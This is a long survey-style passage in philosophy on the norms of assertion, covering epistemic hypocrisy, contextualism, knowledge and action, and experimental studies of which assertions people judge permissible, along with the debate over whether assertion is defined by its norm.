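Carter's later argument, in *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy*, doesn't depend on what people expect of experts. In Carter's example, Irene, who has a child, wants to adopt a husky. Her friend Nina has heard from a reliable adoption agency that a husky called Nymeria is safe around children, and tells Irene so. Irene adopts the dog. Nina also wants a husky that is safe around children, but she wouldn't have adopted Nymeria without better evidence.

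Carter calls this epistemic hypocrisy. Nina expects Irene to rely on a claim that Nina wouldn't rely on without stronger support. Irene would have reason to be annoyed if she found out, but not if Nina had been willing to adopt Nymeria and couldn't afford the fee. To turn this into an objection to the sufficiency claim, Carter supposes that the agency's word is enough for Nina to know that the dog is safe, though her evidence could be better. Carter then proposes a further norm, that people should assert p only if they accept it on grounds they would act on.

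Carter doesn't think this norm could replace the others. In one example, Joe, who has no medical knowledge, tells a friend taking the blood thinner warfarin that drinking is perfectly safe. Joe isn't a hypocrite, because he would drink in the same situation, but he still shouldn't say this. Carter concludes that different assertions may be subject to different epistemic norms.

Nina's behaviour seems wrong, but it is doubtful that the wrong is epistemic. Carter says it is, because Nina could properly have spoken if her evidence had been good enough for her to act on. Brown makes a similar inference about the affair, and Simion's reply applies here too. Nina's evidence is the same whether she is a hypocrite or merely short of money. The difference is that the hypocrite keeps quiet about a doubt that would matter to Irene. She could fix this by adding, "though I'd want to find out more before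 I had her in my own house."

### If the standard shifts, does "know" shift too?

Defenders of the sufficiency claim still have to explain why people become more cautious when more is at stake. Suppose a woman remembers from a visit two weeks ago that her bank opens on Saturdays. On an ordinary Friday, she can say that the bank is open tomorrow and that she knows it is. But if she will lose her house unless she pays in a cheque this weekend, and somebody reminds her that banks sometimes change their hours, she had better not say either.

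DeRose uses pairs of cases like this to support contextualism, the view that the standard someone must meet to count as "knowing" something depends on the conversation in which the word is used. In the same way, a man may count as "tall" in a conversation about his family but not in one about basketball. Invariantists, who reject contextualism, reply that DeRose has confused what is true with what is appropriate to say. On their view, the woman knows in both cases, but it would be inappropriate to say so when her house is at stake.

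DeRose turns this reply against them. It assumes that the standard for proper assertion changes with the context, and if knowledge *is* that standard, then the standard for knowledge must change as well. Turri, in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Someone knows p if and only if they are well enough positioned to assert p.
2. Whether someone is well enough positioned to assert p shifts with context.
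3. So the conditions under which "They know p" is true shift with context.

Line 1 combines the knowledge norm with the sufficiency claim, and the argument depends on both. If knowledge were necessary for proper assertion but not always sufficient, the woman could know in both conversations that the bank was open but need more than knowledge to assert it properly in the second. Anyone who agrees with Brown about the affair can therefore resist DeRose's conclusion.

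One can also accept line 1 and resist the conclusion. *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist* argues that DeRose uses "warranted assertability" in two senses. An assertion can be warranted because it follows the rule of assertion, or because it is appropriate given everything that matters in the situation. On this view, the rule stays the same, but practical considerations affect how much it matters to follow the rule. This fits Williamson's example of shouting "That is your train" to a friend who is in a hurry.

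Sanford Goldberg thinks the norm varies between conversations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his norm requires speakers to have the relevant authority for what they say, and how much authority is enough depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably take for granted, including what the listeners need and how good the available information is likely to be. Knowledge may be the default requirement, but reasonable belief might be enough in a philosophy seminar, where everyone understands that the speakers' theories are controversial. Other conversations might require certainty. This view accounts for the seminar, but Goldberg still has to explain why people say "You don't know that!" so often if knowledge is only one of several possible requirements.

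Turri denies line 2 instead. The same words can perform different acts in different settings. "Yes" can be an assertion, a promise or an apology, depending on the question. A witness who says under oath that the defendant entered the building before dusk is *swearing* to it. Turri ranks such acts by how much of their credibility speakers put at risk. Guessing ranks lowest, followed by conjecturing, then asserting, with swearing and guaranteeing at the top. The more credibility an act puts at risk, the better the speaker's epistemic position must be. On this view, "The bank's open tomorrow" would be an ordinary assertion on an ordinary Friday but a guarantee when the house is at stake. The requirement for assertion would be knowledge in both cases.

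If that is right, the woman should be able to avoid the stricter requirement by saying that she isn't giving a guarantee. "It's open tomorrow, though I can't guarantee it" does sound better than the flat statement, which gives Turri some support. But it might also sound better because she is warning listeners not to rely on her too much, and DeRose, Goldberg and Simion could all explain that.

### Acting on what one knows

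Caution about the bank affects what the woman should do as well as what she should say. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley propose a norm for action that resembles the knowledge norm of assertion, on which you should treat p as a reason for acting only if you know that p. People do criticise decisions in this way. If someone turns down cheap health insurance on the grounds that they will stay healthy, their family may object that they don't *know* they will.

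Hawthorne also argues from a lottery. Someone has paid a dollar for one of 10,000 tickets, and the prize is $5,000. Before the draw, a stranger offers a penny for the ticket. The owner reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring in nothing and selling it will bring in a penny, and concludes that he ought to sell. This is terrible reasoning, even though the ticket is 99.99% likely to lose. According to Hawthorne, this is because the owner doesn't know that the ticket will lose and so can't use that as a premise.

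It is possible to explain the mistake without mentioning knowledge. On average, keeping the ticket is worth

(1/10,000) × $5,000 = $0.50,

which is fifty times what the stranger is offering. The owner goes wrong by treating a small but valuable chance as no chance at all. But people have to ignore *some* possibilities in order to make any decision, and this calculation doesn't say which. Brian Weatherson suggests that knowledge does. If the owner knew that the ticket had lost, they could leave the prize out of the calculation, and it would make sense to take the penny.

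Decisions based on probabilities are a harder problem for Hawthorne and Stanley. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain can sensibly take an umbrella without knowing that it will rain. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that this person's reason is the probability of rain, which the person knows. Critics reply that people often act sensibly on a degree of confidence without knowing exactly how confident they are. Acting on a reasonable belief that falls short of knowledge also seems fine. Hawthorne and Stanley reply, as defenders of the knowledge norm of assertion do, that someone who does this breaks the norm but has an excuse.

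John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley also claim that knowledge is *sufficient* for treating something as a reason. Their full principle is that when the best option depends on whether p is true, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath doubt that knowledge is necessary, but they too defend principles on which it is sufficient.

This led some philosophers to conclude that the stakes affect whether people know things. Suppose the woman could pay in the cheque today, after a long wait, or come back tomorrow:

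1. If she knows that the bank is open tomorrow, she can properly act on that and come back tomorrow.
2. With her house at stake, she can't properly act on it.
3. So with her house at stake, she doesn't know it.

On an ordinary Friday, with the same evidence, she does know. This view, called pragmatic encroachment, differs from contextualism because it makes the woman's own situation decisive, not the situation of whoever is talking about her. If the stakes are high for her but not for a stranger who says, "She knows it's open tomorrow," a contextualist can count the stranger's statement as true, but on the pragmatic view it is false.

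The argument is valid, but line 1 is open to doubt. A nurse who knows which drug is in a syringe should still check the label before injecting it. It seems more natural to say that the nurse should double-check something they know than that the danger has made them stop knowing it. If so, knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it, and the stakes can affect what people should do without affecting what they know.

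### Do assertion and action have the same standard?

If knowledge is the standard for both assertion and action, there may be just one norm, since asserting is a way of acting. The knowledge norm of assertion would then be a special case of a more general norm, whereas Williamson thinks it is specific to assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* finds the case against this common-standard view compelling, and cites Brown's *Assertion and Practical Reasoning* (2012) and a 2014 paper by Gerken. Gerken accepts that the norms for assertion and action have a similar structure but denies that they always require the same thing.

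Speakers and hearers can have different decisions to make, so a speaker may be able to act on something without being in a position to assert it. A host who merely dislikes cheese may remember making the frozen curry well enough to take a plate, but apparently not well enough to tell a severely allergic guest flatly that it contains no cheese. This seems to weaken one argument for a common standard for action and assertion. The argument relies on what Carter calls the licensing view, an idea taken from Brown that one function of assertion is to entitle hearers to rely on what the speaker says when they decide what to do. A common standard might seem to follow, since it would then make sense for people to assert only what is fit to act on.

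Supporters of pragmatic encroachment can't easily explain this by saying that the guest's allergy stops the host from knowing. If it did, then by their own principles the host also couldn't rely on the memory when choosing what to eat, which seems absurd. Simion's approach does better, since the host's memory could meet the same standard for eating and asserting, while the need for extra care is moral.

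The speaker can also have more at stake than the hearer. The woman whose house is at stake might refuse to rely on her memory of the bank's opening hours, but still tell a passing tourist, "It's open on Saturdays." This seems fine if the tourist only wants to change some money. The case suggests that Carter's rule should be adjusted to depend on whether speakers would act on their evidence in the hearer's situation, rather than in their own.

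## Experiments on which assertions people permit

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about cases like the stolen cat. Since 2013, experimenters have put similar cases to several thousand other people, most of them Americans paid a small amount through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs. The early results favoured a factive norm, which only true assertions can meet. Most later results favour a justification norm, and much of the dispute is about how participants understood the word "should".

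### Maria's missing watch

In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri told 61 people about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember them all. She keeps an inventory, which she knows to be extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and the others read that it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Only 3% said no when the inventory was right, but over 80% said no when it was wrong, although Maria had the same evidence in both versions.

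The result held in several follow-ups. In one, some participants were first asked whether it was reasonable for Maria to think she owned the watch, and 68% of them still said that she shouldn't tell her guest that she did. The stakes made little difference. When a neighbour asked out of idle curiosity, 71% thought Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch, compared with 74% when a federal prosecutor asked. About three-quarters of the participants in these follow-ups said that the truth had mattered more to them than Maria's evidence.

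Another 116 people chose what Maria should say from seven answers, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was right, most chose "I do have one" or "I definitely do have one". When it was wrong, the most common choice was "I probably do have one", and very few chose "I do have one". Turri takes this as further support for a factive norm.

But a surprising number of participants wanted Maria to *deny* having the watch. All her evidence supports her having it, so she doesn't know that she lacks it, and saying that she lacks it would break both the knowledge norm and the justification norm. These participants seem to have been giving the correct answer to the guest's question, not judging what Maria was entitled to say.

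### Knowledge against belief and evidence

Maria's false claim would break both the truth norm and the knowledge norm. In 2015 Turri tried to test knowledge more directly. In one story, a customer asks Mallory, who manages a coffee shop, whether the coffee is from Colombia. Some participants read that Mallory knows it is, and others read that she doesn't know. Across this story and three similar ones, with 193 participants in all, 94% of those who read that the speaker knew agreed that the speaker should make the claim, compared with 4% of those who read that the speaker didn't know.

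Someone who "doesn't know whether" the coffee is from Colombia may have no opinion about it, so Turri ran two more versions. In one, with 95 participants, Mallory always believed that the coffee was from Colombia. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that she should say so was 5.50 when she also knew it and 2.53 when she didn't. In the other, with 85 participants, she always had evidence, and the averages were 5.69 and 3.19.

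These results count against the belief norm, but they are less of a problem for the justification norm, which requires *good enough* evidence. If a story says that Mallory has some evidence but doesn't know, readers will naturally assume that the evidence isn't very good.

Turri and Wesley Buckwalter also asked over 600 people whether various characters should write something down, and whether it was true, believed, well supported and known. Participants' judgements about knowledge best predicted what they thought the characters should write. Turri, Friedman and Keefner (2017) reported a similar result for assertion, in which knowledge was a better predictor than belief, truth or certainty. These correlations support a link between knowledge and assertion, but people may be readier to say that someone knows something because they already think that the person should speak up.

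### Asking what is permitted or appropriate

Kneer, in *The norm of assertion* (2018), objects that "should" is too strong a word for testing a norm of assertion. A speaker might be permitted to say something even if it isn't true that they should say it, just as people might be permitted to wear jeans to a party even if it isn't true that they should.

Kneer told 337 people about June, who is at a station when a friend rings and asks her the time. The platform clock says 5.30. In one version, the clock works. In another, a Gettier case, it stopped weeks ago but happens to be right. In the last, it has stopped and the real time is 4.18. Different participants judged whether June *should* say that it is 5.30, whether she is *permitted* to, or whether it is *appropriate*.

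In the Gettier case, 95% of participants thought that June should say it was 5.30, though only 38% thought she knew it was. When the time was wrong, 65% still thought she should say it was 5.30, and 85% thought saying so was permitted or appropriate. Hardly any of them had misread the story as one in which it really was 5.30.

A second story, tested on 350 people, gave similar results. Bob's friend Jill drove a Buick for years, so he believes she drives an American car. He doesn't know that she now has a Mercedes. Of the participants who read this version, 65% thought Bob should say Jill drives an American car, and 90% thought it would be appropriate for him to say so.

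Kneer then tested, with 149 participants, whether belief alone is enough to permit an assertion. Carlos, at an airport, tells a woman that the Paris flight leaves from gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93% of participants approved of what he said. When he merely had a hunch, 16% approved, although 85% agreed that he believed it. These results count heavily against the belief norm.

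Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, repeated the stories about Jill's car and the airport with 1,091 people in the three countries. When Jill had switched to a German car, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese still thought that Bob should say she drives an American one. At least 96% in each country approved of what Carlos said when he had read the board, but no more than 12% did when he had a hunch. Answers did not differ significantly between countries, which shows that people in quite different places judge these two stories alike, though they may not agree about other stories. Turri and Park (2018) had reported support for the knowledge norm from Korean speakers.

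### Does Bob know, or only think he knows?

In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), Turri found a flaw in Kneer's comparison of knowledge and assertion. Participants could answer yes or no when asked whether Bob should speak, but they had to choose between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked about knowledge. Earlier research had found that people credit others with knowledge less often when given such a choice.

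Turri gave the story to 201 people, this time with matching answers to both questions. When Jill's car was really German, the results were:

| Answers on offer | Bob should say it | Bob knows it |
|---|---|---|
| "should" or "should not"; "knows" or "doesn't know" | 93% | 60% |
| "actually should" or "only thinks he should"; "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows" | 22% | 2% |

The criticism is fair, because the gap between the two judgements shrinks greatly when the answers match. Overall, 28% of participants who read the false version said that Bob should make the claim but doesn't know it.

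However, the first row is also a problem for a factive norm. When participants had the plain answers, whether Jill's car was American or German made no significant difference to their views on what Bob should say, and 60% said that Bob knows something false. Turri suggests that people who get plain answers sometimes report how things seem to the character. If so, they may be saying that *from Bob's point of view* he knows and should speak. Both the excuse reply and the justification norm would lead us to expect this.

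The second set of answers has the opposite problem. Readers know that Jill drives a Mercedes, and the option "only thinks he should" prompts them to use that information. They can choose that option because Bob's answer would be wrong, even if they don't think he would break any rule by giving it.

Turri's own claim is also weaker than Williamson's. Turri thinks that the knowledge norm of assertion tolerates exceptions, like the rule that people should give to charity, which nobody breaks just by giving nothing today. Turri takes the experiments to show a strong general tendency to connect what people should say with what they know. Williamson's norm applies to every assertion, so evidence of a tendency can't establish it. Turri also grants that what people are permitted to say may differ from what they should say.

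### Why the stories give different results

In *No Knowledge Required* (2019), Reuter and Brössel returned to the story of Maria and her watches. They suspected that participants had thought her evidence inadequate because the original story mentions that she knows the inventory isn't perfect. They also preferred to ask what she was permitted to say. They tested the change to the story and the change to the question, separately and together, with 213 participants.

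When the story mentioned that Maria's records were fallible, 18.5% of participants thought she should claim to have the missing watch, much as in Turri's study. But 76.9% thought she was permitted to. When the story didn't mention this, 62.5% thought she should, and 87.8% thought she was permitted to.

In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2020), Turri repeated the original experiment with 210 people but deleted the sentence about fallibility from half of the stories. This made no difference. Overall, 19% thought that Maria should make the claim when it was false, and 93% when it was true. Turri points out that Reuter and Brössel had made other changes to the story. For example, in their story Maria has already answered her guest, and the version without the sentence about fallibility says that the database was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to Maria".

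The last change may matter more than it seems. For each study, the table shows how many participants approved of a false but well-supported assertion, and whether participants were told outright that the speaker was unaware of the mistake.

| Study | Speaker | Story says speaker is unaware | Question | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turri (2013) | Maria | no | should | under 20% |
| Kneer (2018) | June | yes | should | 65% |
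| Kneer (2018) | June | yes | permitted or appropriate | 85% |
| Kneer (2018) | Bob | yes | should | 65% |
| Turri (2018) | Bob | yes | should, with plain answers | 93% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria | no | should | 18.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria | no | permitted | 76.9% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria | yes | should | 62.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria | yes | permitted | 87.8% |
| Turri (2020) | Maria | no | should | 19% |

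When participants were asked whether the speaker should make the assertion, fewer than one in five approved if the story didn't mention that the speaker was unaware, and more than three in five approved if it did. The stories also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the mention caused the difference. But a reminder that June doesn't know the clock has stopped probably encourages readers to think about what makes sense for *her* to say. Without a reminder, they may think only about which answer is right.

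### Two meanings of "should"

"Should" can concern what would serve a person's aims, given all the facts, or what a rule or duty requires of her. Only the second sense is relevant to a norm of assertion. Suppose a walker heading for a village reaches a fork where the signpost wrongly points right. Someone watching from a hill might say, "She should go left," because that is the way there. This is the first sense of "should", since the walker wouldn't be breaking a rule if she followed the signpost.

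In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) suspected that Turri's participants had been thinking of Maria's aims. She wants to give her guest the right answer, and saying that she has the watch won't achieve that. Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the experiment and asked the people who said "should not" what they meant. Most meant that making the claim wouldn't serve Maria's aims, not that it would violate a norm.

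They then changed the tenses so that participants judged an assertion the speaker had already made. Advising someone about a remark they have already made makes little sense, so asking whether they should have made it sounds more like asking about a norm. Most participants now understood it that way, and they overwhelmingly approved of false assertions that the speaker had good reason to believe.

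Turri had tried to rule out practical interpretations in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017). Participants judged whether a character should make an assertion, and also rated how true, moral, rational, polite, legal and foolish it would be. Truth was the best predictor of what they thought the character should say. This is good evidence that they weren't thinking about manners or the law. But we would expect the same result on Marsili and Wiegmann's interpretation, because someone who wants to answer a question correctly needs to say something true.

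### A driver with a faulty speedometer

If people approve of false assertions because the speakers have an excuse, the surveys don't refute the knowledge norm. Turri tested this idea in 2013 with a story about driving. A mechanic has accidentally thrown off Doreen's speedometer, so it reads 55 miles per hour when she is doing 60. The limit is 55. Turri counted only participants who agreed that Doreen was over the limit. Of these, 97% thought nobody should criticise her for it, and only 49% said driving at that speed was incorrect in any sense.

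Turri calls this tendency excuse validation. People who excuse someone for blamelessly breaking a rule also tend to deny that the person did anything incorrect. Other participants read about Robert, who tells his dinner guests that there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library, just after a thief has stolen it. Of these, 96% said that nobody should criticise Robert, and 46% said that his statement was in some sense incorrect. Turri argues that the two stories drew such similar answers because Robert also broke a rule, one that requires assertions to be true. The two stories had 65 participants in total.

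Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, answer that "incorrect" can simply mean "false". Some participants may have said that Robert's statement was incorrect because there was no coin in the library, without thinking about rules. This makes the similarity between the two stories much less impressive.

Kneer and Marsili, who are parties to the dispute, also doubt that excuse validation is common enough to explain why people approve of well-supported false assertions. Far more than half of participants usually approve of such assertions, but in a later study by Turri and Peter Blouw (2015), between 49% and 56% of people denied that someone who blamelessly broke a rule had broken it. The comparison is shaky, though, because participants answered different questions. People who think that Doreen's speed was in *some* sense incorrect might still call it appropriate for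 her to drive as she did.

Marsili and Wiegmann ran a better test. Turri and Blouw had found that excuse validation disappears if participants can say that someone broke the rule unintentionally, so Marsili and Wiegmann let their participants say that the speaker had violated a norm inadvertently. Almost nobody chose this answer, and the vast majority said that the speaker hadn't violated a norm at all. This is strong evidence that most people weren't merely excusing the speaker.

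Kneer's remaining experiment from 2018 is harder to interpret. Its 297 participants read about Julie, who tells her husband that there is yoghurt in the fridge. Depending on the version, she knows this, is right by luck, or has carelessly bought sour cream instead. Participants rated whether she should say it, or whether it was appropriate for her to say it. They also rated whether it was true, whether she knew it, whether her belief was justified, and whether anyone could reproach her for saying it.

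Kneer used a mediation analysis to find out which ratings explained why people approved less in some versions. Let V be the version of the story, J the rating of Julie's justification, and A the rating of her assertion. If V affects A only by affecting J,

V → J → A,

then V should make no further difference to A once the analysis takes J into account. Kneer found this pattern for justification, but not for knowledge, truth or reproach. Kneer and Marsili conclude that participants weren't just excusing Julie, because then the ratings of reproach should have explained the differences.

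This adds less than the test with the word "inadvertently". Good reasons are what excuse a speaker who says something false, so defenders of the excuse reply would also expect justification to matter. The false version also makes Julie careless, which weakens her justification, so it can't show what difference truth alone makes.

### Good reasons, reputation and danger

Reuter and Brössel also tested whether truth or justification matters more to people when they judge whether an assertion is permissible. Robert tells Anne that their friend Jill is at a party. In one version, Jill had told him that she was going but later changed her mind. In the other, she had told him that she wasn't going but went after all, and he has forgotten what she said. Among 83 participants, 81.0% thought that Robert was permitted to make the false but justified claim, and 17.1% thought that he was permitted to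 make the true but unjustified one.

They got similar results with 87 people and a story about Maria. In one version, she says there is a Rolex in her safe, not knowing that a burglar has just taken it, and 90.9% approved of her saying so. In the other, she has forgotten that she owns the watch and denies having it. She is right, because a burglar has taken it, but only 25.6% approved.

Turri calls these comparisons uninformative because too many things change between versions. For example, Maria makes a claim in one version and denies it in the other. But this objection doesn't apply to the party case, because Robert says the same thing in both versions. The answers are a serious problem for the view that assertion requires only truth.

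In the same reply, Turri questions what people mean by "justified". Another 399 participants read about Maria's inventory and judged whether her evidence justified her in *thinking* that she had the watch, or in *saying* so. Some participants chose between "does justify" and "does not justify". When the inventory was right, nearly all of them chose "does justify". When it was wrong, 71% said that her evidence justified thinking she had the watch, but only 40% said that it justified saying so. When the options were instead "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", those two figures fell to 20% and 10%.

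This suggests that, unlike most philosophers, people sometimes use "justify" only for evidence that turned out to be right. But that doesn't seem to explain the verdicts on Bob, since the vast majority of participants in Kneer's three countries called his false belief about Jill's car justified. The 71% and 40% also suggest that people expect more from a speaker than from someone who keeps a belief to themselves.

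Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) studied how assertions affect a speaker's reputation. According to Kneer and Marsili, people who confidently said something false on good evidence didn't lose credibility, while people who confidently said something true without good evidence lost some. The method avoids the ambiguity of "should" and "permitted" by asking participants how far they would trust a speaker. But it doesn't test a norm directly. Someone who was unlucky once may be just as reliable next time, so listeners have no reason to trust them less, even if the assertion broke a rule.

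People are also more tolerant of warnings. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Assertions Really Adhere Strictly to Norms?*, gave 562 people in China variations on the airport story. When Jack merely had a feeling that the flight to France left from gate 24, 9% thought he could say so, but 55% thought he could say there was danger at gate 24 when he had only a premonition that the building might collapse there. If he had read a notice about structural damage, 90% thought he could give the warning.

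Zhang and colleagues conclude that people apply a looser norm to threatening information. Another explanation is that the norm stays the same but matters less when someone may get hurt, much as it matters less when Williamson's speaker shouts "That is your train" without being sure. Asking whether Jack *can* say there is danger doesn't distinguish these explanations.

### Taking back what one has said

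Lee's defence of the knowledge norm treated the need to retract an assertion as a sign that it had broken the norm. A study by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin (2014), which Kneer and Marsili discuss, gives some reason to doubt this. In the study, Sally has no way to tell where Joe is, and says that he might be in Boston. Then George gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants tended to think that what Sally said wasn't false, but that it would be appropriate for her to take it back.

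When Kneer repeated the experiment, participants thought it would be appropriate for Sally to retract her remark, but not that she was required to. People can therefore welcome a retraction because the remark is no longer useful, without thinking the speaker did anything wrong.

### Animals and children

Turri also supports the knowledge norm with research on how animals keep their signals honest. Male house sparrows and female paper wasps have markings that show how well they fight, and other members of the species may attack an individual whose markings exaggerate its strength. Ground squirrels pay less attention to callers that often raise false alarms. Human communication would also break down if people could mislead one another without penalty, and Turri suggests that a socially enforced knowledge norm helps to prevent this.

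Kneer and Marsili reply that these animals at most penalise *false* signals, which would support a truth norm. If a squirrel mistakes the wind for a predator and calls out when a predator really is nearby, the other squirrels ought to penalise the caller under a knowledge norm. There is no evidence that any of these species does anything so sophisticated. Human communication also differs from animal signalling in so many ways that the two could easily have different norms.

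Another of Turri's examples fits knowledge better. A sparrow can recognise a neighbour because the neighbour answers one of the sparrow's songs with another. An intruder hasn't had time to learn the other songs, so only a bird with the right information can give this answer. But anyone can say "The 8.15 is late", whether or not they have looked at the departures board. The comparison explains why listeners would like signals that only knowers can give, but not how a norm could turn assertions into such signals.

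The evidence from children has a similar gap. Three- and four-year-olds prefer to trust people who have been reliable before. In a study by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005), some children explained their distrust by saying that a speaker didn't know things, while others said she was sneaky or had said wrong things. As Kneer and Marsili point out, the speaker could have broken several norms by making these mistakes, and the studies weren't designed to tell those norms apart. Young children may also be unable to make such fine distinctions, though psychologists disagree about whether children understand knowledge before belief.

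### What a survey can establish

People can follow rules they can't state. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", although few could explain why, and linguists work out the rule from judgements like these. Turri assumes assertion can be studied the same way, and most of the other experimenters seem to agree. If so, even if people's theories about assertion are not good evidence of its rules, their verdicts on particular assertions are.

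But a participant's verdict in a survey doesn't show which standard they applied. Someone who says that Maria was permitted to speak might mean that she followed the rule for assertions, or only that she acted acceptably on the whole. Marsili and Wiegmann asked participants which they meant, which makes their experiments particularly useful. Even so, people may report their reasons for a verdict less reliably than the verdict itself.

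Evidence that people require assertions to be true would also not favour the knowledge norm over the truth norm, since both forbid false assertions. Robert's lucky remark about the party counts against the truth norm, but the knowledge norm and a justification norm both forbid it. To support the knowledge norm in particular, experimenters need to show that people object to assertions that are true and justified but not known.

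The stopped clock is such a case, and 95% of Kneer's participants thought that June should tell her friend the time. Turri had found the opposite with other Gettier cases in 2016, but he had made people choose between combinations such as "didn't know, but should say it" and "didn't know, and shouldn't say it". Kneer objects that the first combination sounds like a recommendation to say something without good reason. Turri's objection to mismatched answers also applies to Kneer's finding that only 38% thought June knew the time.

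A fairer test would ask some people only whether June may say that it is 5.30 and others only whether she knows it, and would give both groups equally plain answer options. Even then, the result might not clearly favour either side. If most people in both groups said yes, their answers would fit a knowledge norm, but only if knowledge is understood in a way that most philosophers reject.

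## Is assertion defined by its norm?

At best, surveys can show that people hold one another's assertions to some standard. Williamson makes the stronger claim that assertion is the one speech act with exactly the knowledge norm. On this view, if a community expected only good evidence behind its flat statements, its members would be performing a different speech act rather than asserting under a laxer rule.

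Ball, in *Speech Acts*, turns the claim into a definition, on which asserting is performing the one speech act that by its nature requires speakers to know what they put forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several claims that this combines:

- Only assertions are subject to the norm.
- Assertions have no other norm simply as assertions.
- Every possible assertion is subject to the norm.
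- The norm identifies assertion, because no other speech act has this norm and no other.

One can accept some of these and reject the rest. DeRose defends a knowledge norm but thinks Williamson gives no real argument that assertion has only one norm, beyond the appeal of a simple theory. Even if the knowledge norm applies to every possible assertion, that doesn't mean that it defines assertion. Kelp and Simion point out in *The C account of assertion* (2018) that moral norms also apply to every possible assertion, and nobody thinks that they define it.

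### Rules that players can break

Williamson models assertion on games. A chess player who slyly moves a bishop along a row makes an illegal move but is still playing chess. Similarly, a liar breaks the rule of assertion but still asserts. To count as playing, Williamson requires only that players be somewhat sensitive to the difference between following the rules and breaking them.

Many philosophers mean something else by a constitutive rule. For John Searle, such rules are more like definitions. Attacking the king so that no move can save it counts as checkmate, and nobody can break that rule, because a failed checkmate is simply not a checkmate. Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion: a 'constitutive' rule?*, argues that philosophers often run two different rules together:

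- One must: assert p only if one knows p.
- One asserts p if and only if, in saying p, one comes under that requirement.

People can break the requirement, but not the definition. Marsili concludes that it is misleading to call the requirement "constitutive".

In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero replies that the rules of real games are requirements too. Under the international laws of chess, a player who breaks the rules three times loses the game, so they must still have been playing it. American rules let an illegal move stand if nobody notices it until both players have made ten more moves. The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry threw illegal pitches throughout his career, and he is in the Hall of Fame. If breaking a constitutive rule ended the game, neither Perry nor his teammates would have been playing baseball. Castling is therefore partly defined by a prohibition,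 since players may not castle when the king is in check.

This makes Williamson's comparison coherent. However, as Maitra and John MacFarlane have objected, his definition identifies the obligation speakers take on when they assert something, but not what they do to take it on. Ball tries to fill the gap with psychological facts about normal assertions, and others appeal to what assertion is for.

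### Cheats, spoilsports and liars

*Assertion, Norms, and Games* (Maitra 2011) argues that the comparison fails when people violate the rules openly. Derek, a baseball batter, has had three strikes and the umpire has ruled him out. He refuses to leave, insisting that spectators would enjoy the game more if he had a fourth. If he persists, he is no longer playing baseball. Maitra calls a violation flagrant if it is intentional and sufficiently marked, and holds that nobody can flagrantly break a game's constitutive rules and still be playing it.

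But flagrant liars do assert things. When the baseball player Pete Rose said, "I'm not a chronic gambler," he knew this was false, and so did most fans. If he hadn't asserted it, it would be hard to explain why they were so angry. Maitra takes Williamson's comparison of asserting with giving orders as a sign that Williamson has the same kind of rule in mind. A student who tells a teacher "There will be no final exam for this class" so obviously lacks the authority that the student hasn't given an order at all.

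Kelp and Simion answer that people can flagrantly break constitutive rules. A footballer who commits an obvious, deliberate foul is still playing football, and someone who says "Maitra's argument just don't work" is still speaking English. García-Carpintero explains that playing a game requires intending to be answerable to its rules, which cheats and foulers can do but a spoilsport like Derek can't.

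Rose was more like the fouler, since he offered his denial as something people could hold him to. A closer match for Derek would be someone who shouts "There's a fire in the kitchen!" and, when asked about it, says he never meant to claim there was one and doesn't see why it matters. It is doubtful that that person has asserted anything, so Maitra's cases don't refute the comparison.

Kelp and Simion still reject the definition, for a related reason. Suppose a friend tries to play draughts but always moves the pieces horizontally or vertically. He isn't playing draughts, even if somebody taught him the wrong rules. They conclude that when an activity has a single constitutive rule, nobody can break that rule nearly every time and still be doing the activity. But a compulsive liar who knows the truth about most things and nearly always says the opposite still makes many assertions.

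The argument isn't only about knowledge. Let C be whatever property the norm requires, and suppose that everything a person knows has C, and that p and ¬p can't both have it. Whenever the liar asserts p while knowing ¬p,

K¬p → C¬p → ¬Cp,

so the liar breaks the norm. This covers truth and justification as well as knowledge, and the liar obviously breaks the belief norm too.

A defender could say that the friend is answerable to different rules, whereas the liar is answerable to the usual ones. But Kelp and Simion think that someone who knows the rules of draughts and secretly breaks them on every move only fools others into believing that they are playing. People who discovered the trick might well agree, but people who find out about a compulsive liar don't conclude that the liar never asserted anything. Constantly breaking the rules therefore seems more compatible with making assertions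 than with playing a game.

### Disagreement about the rule

Philosophers have argued about the norm of assertion since 1996, and unlike chess players, they have no rulebook to consult. Pagin (2016), in *Problems with Norms of Assertion*, argues that this disagreement undermines any attempt to use the norm to explain how speakers understand assertion. If people recognised assertions by knowing the norm, everyone who can recognise assertions ought to agree on what the norm is.

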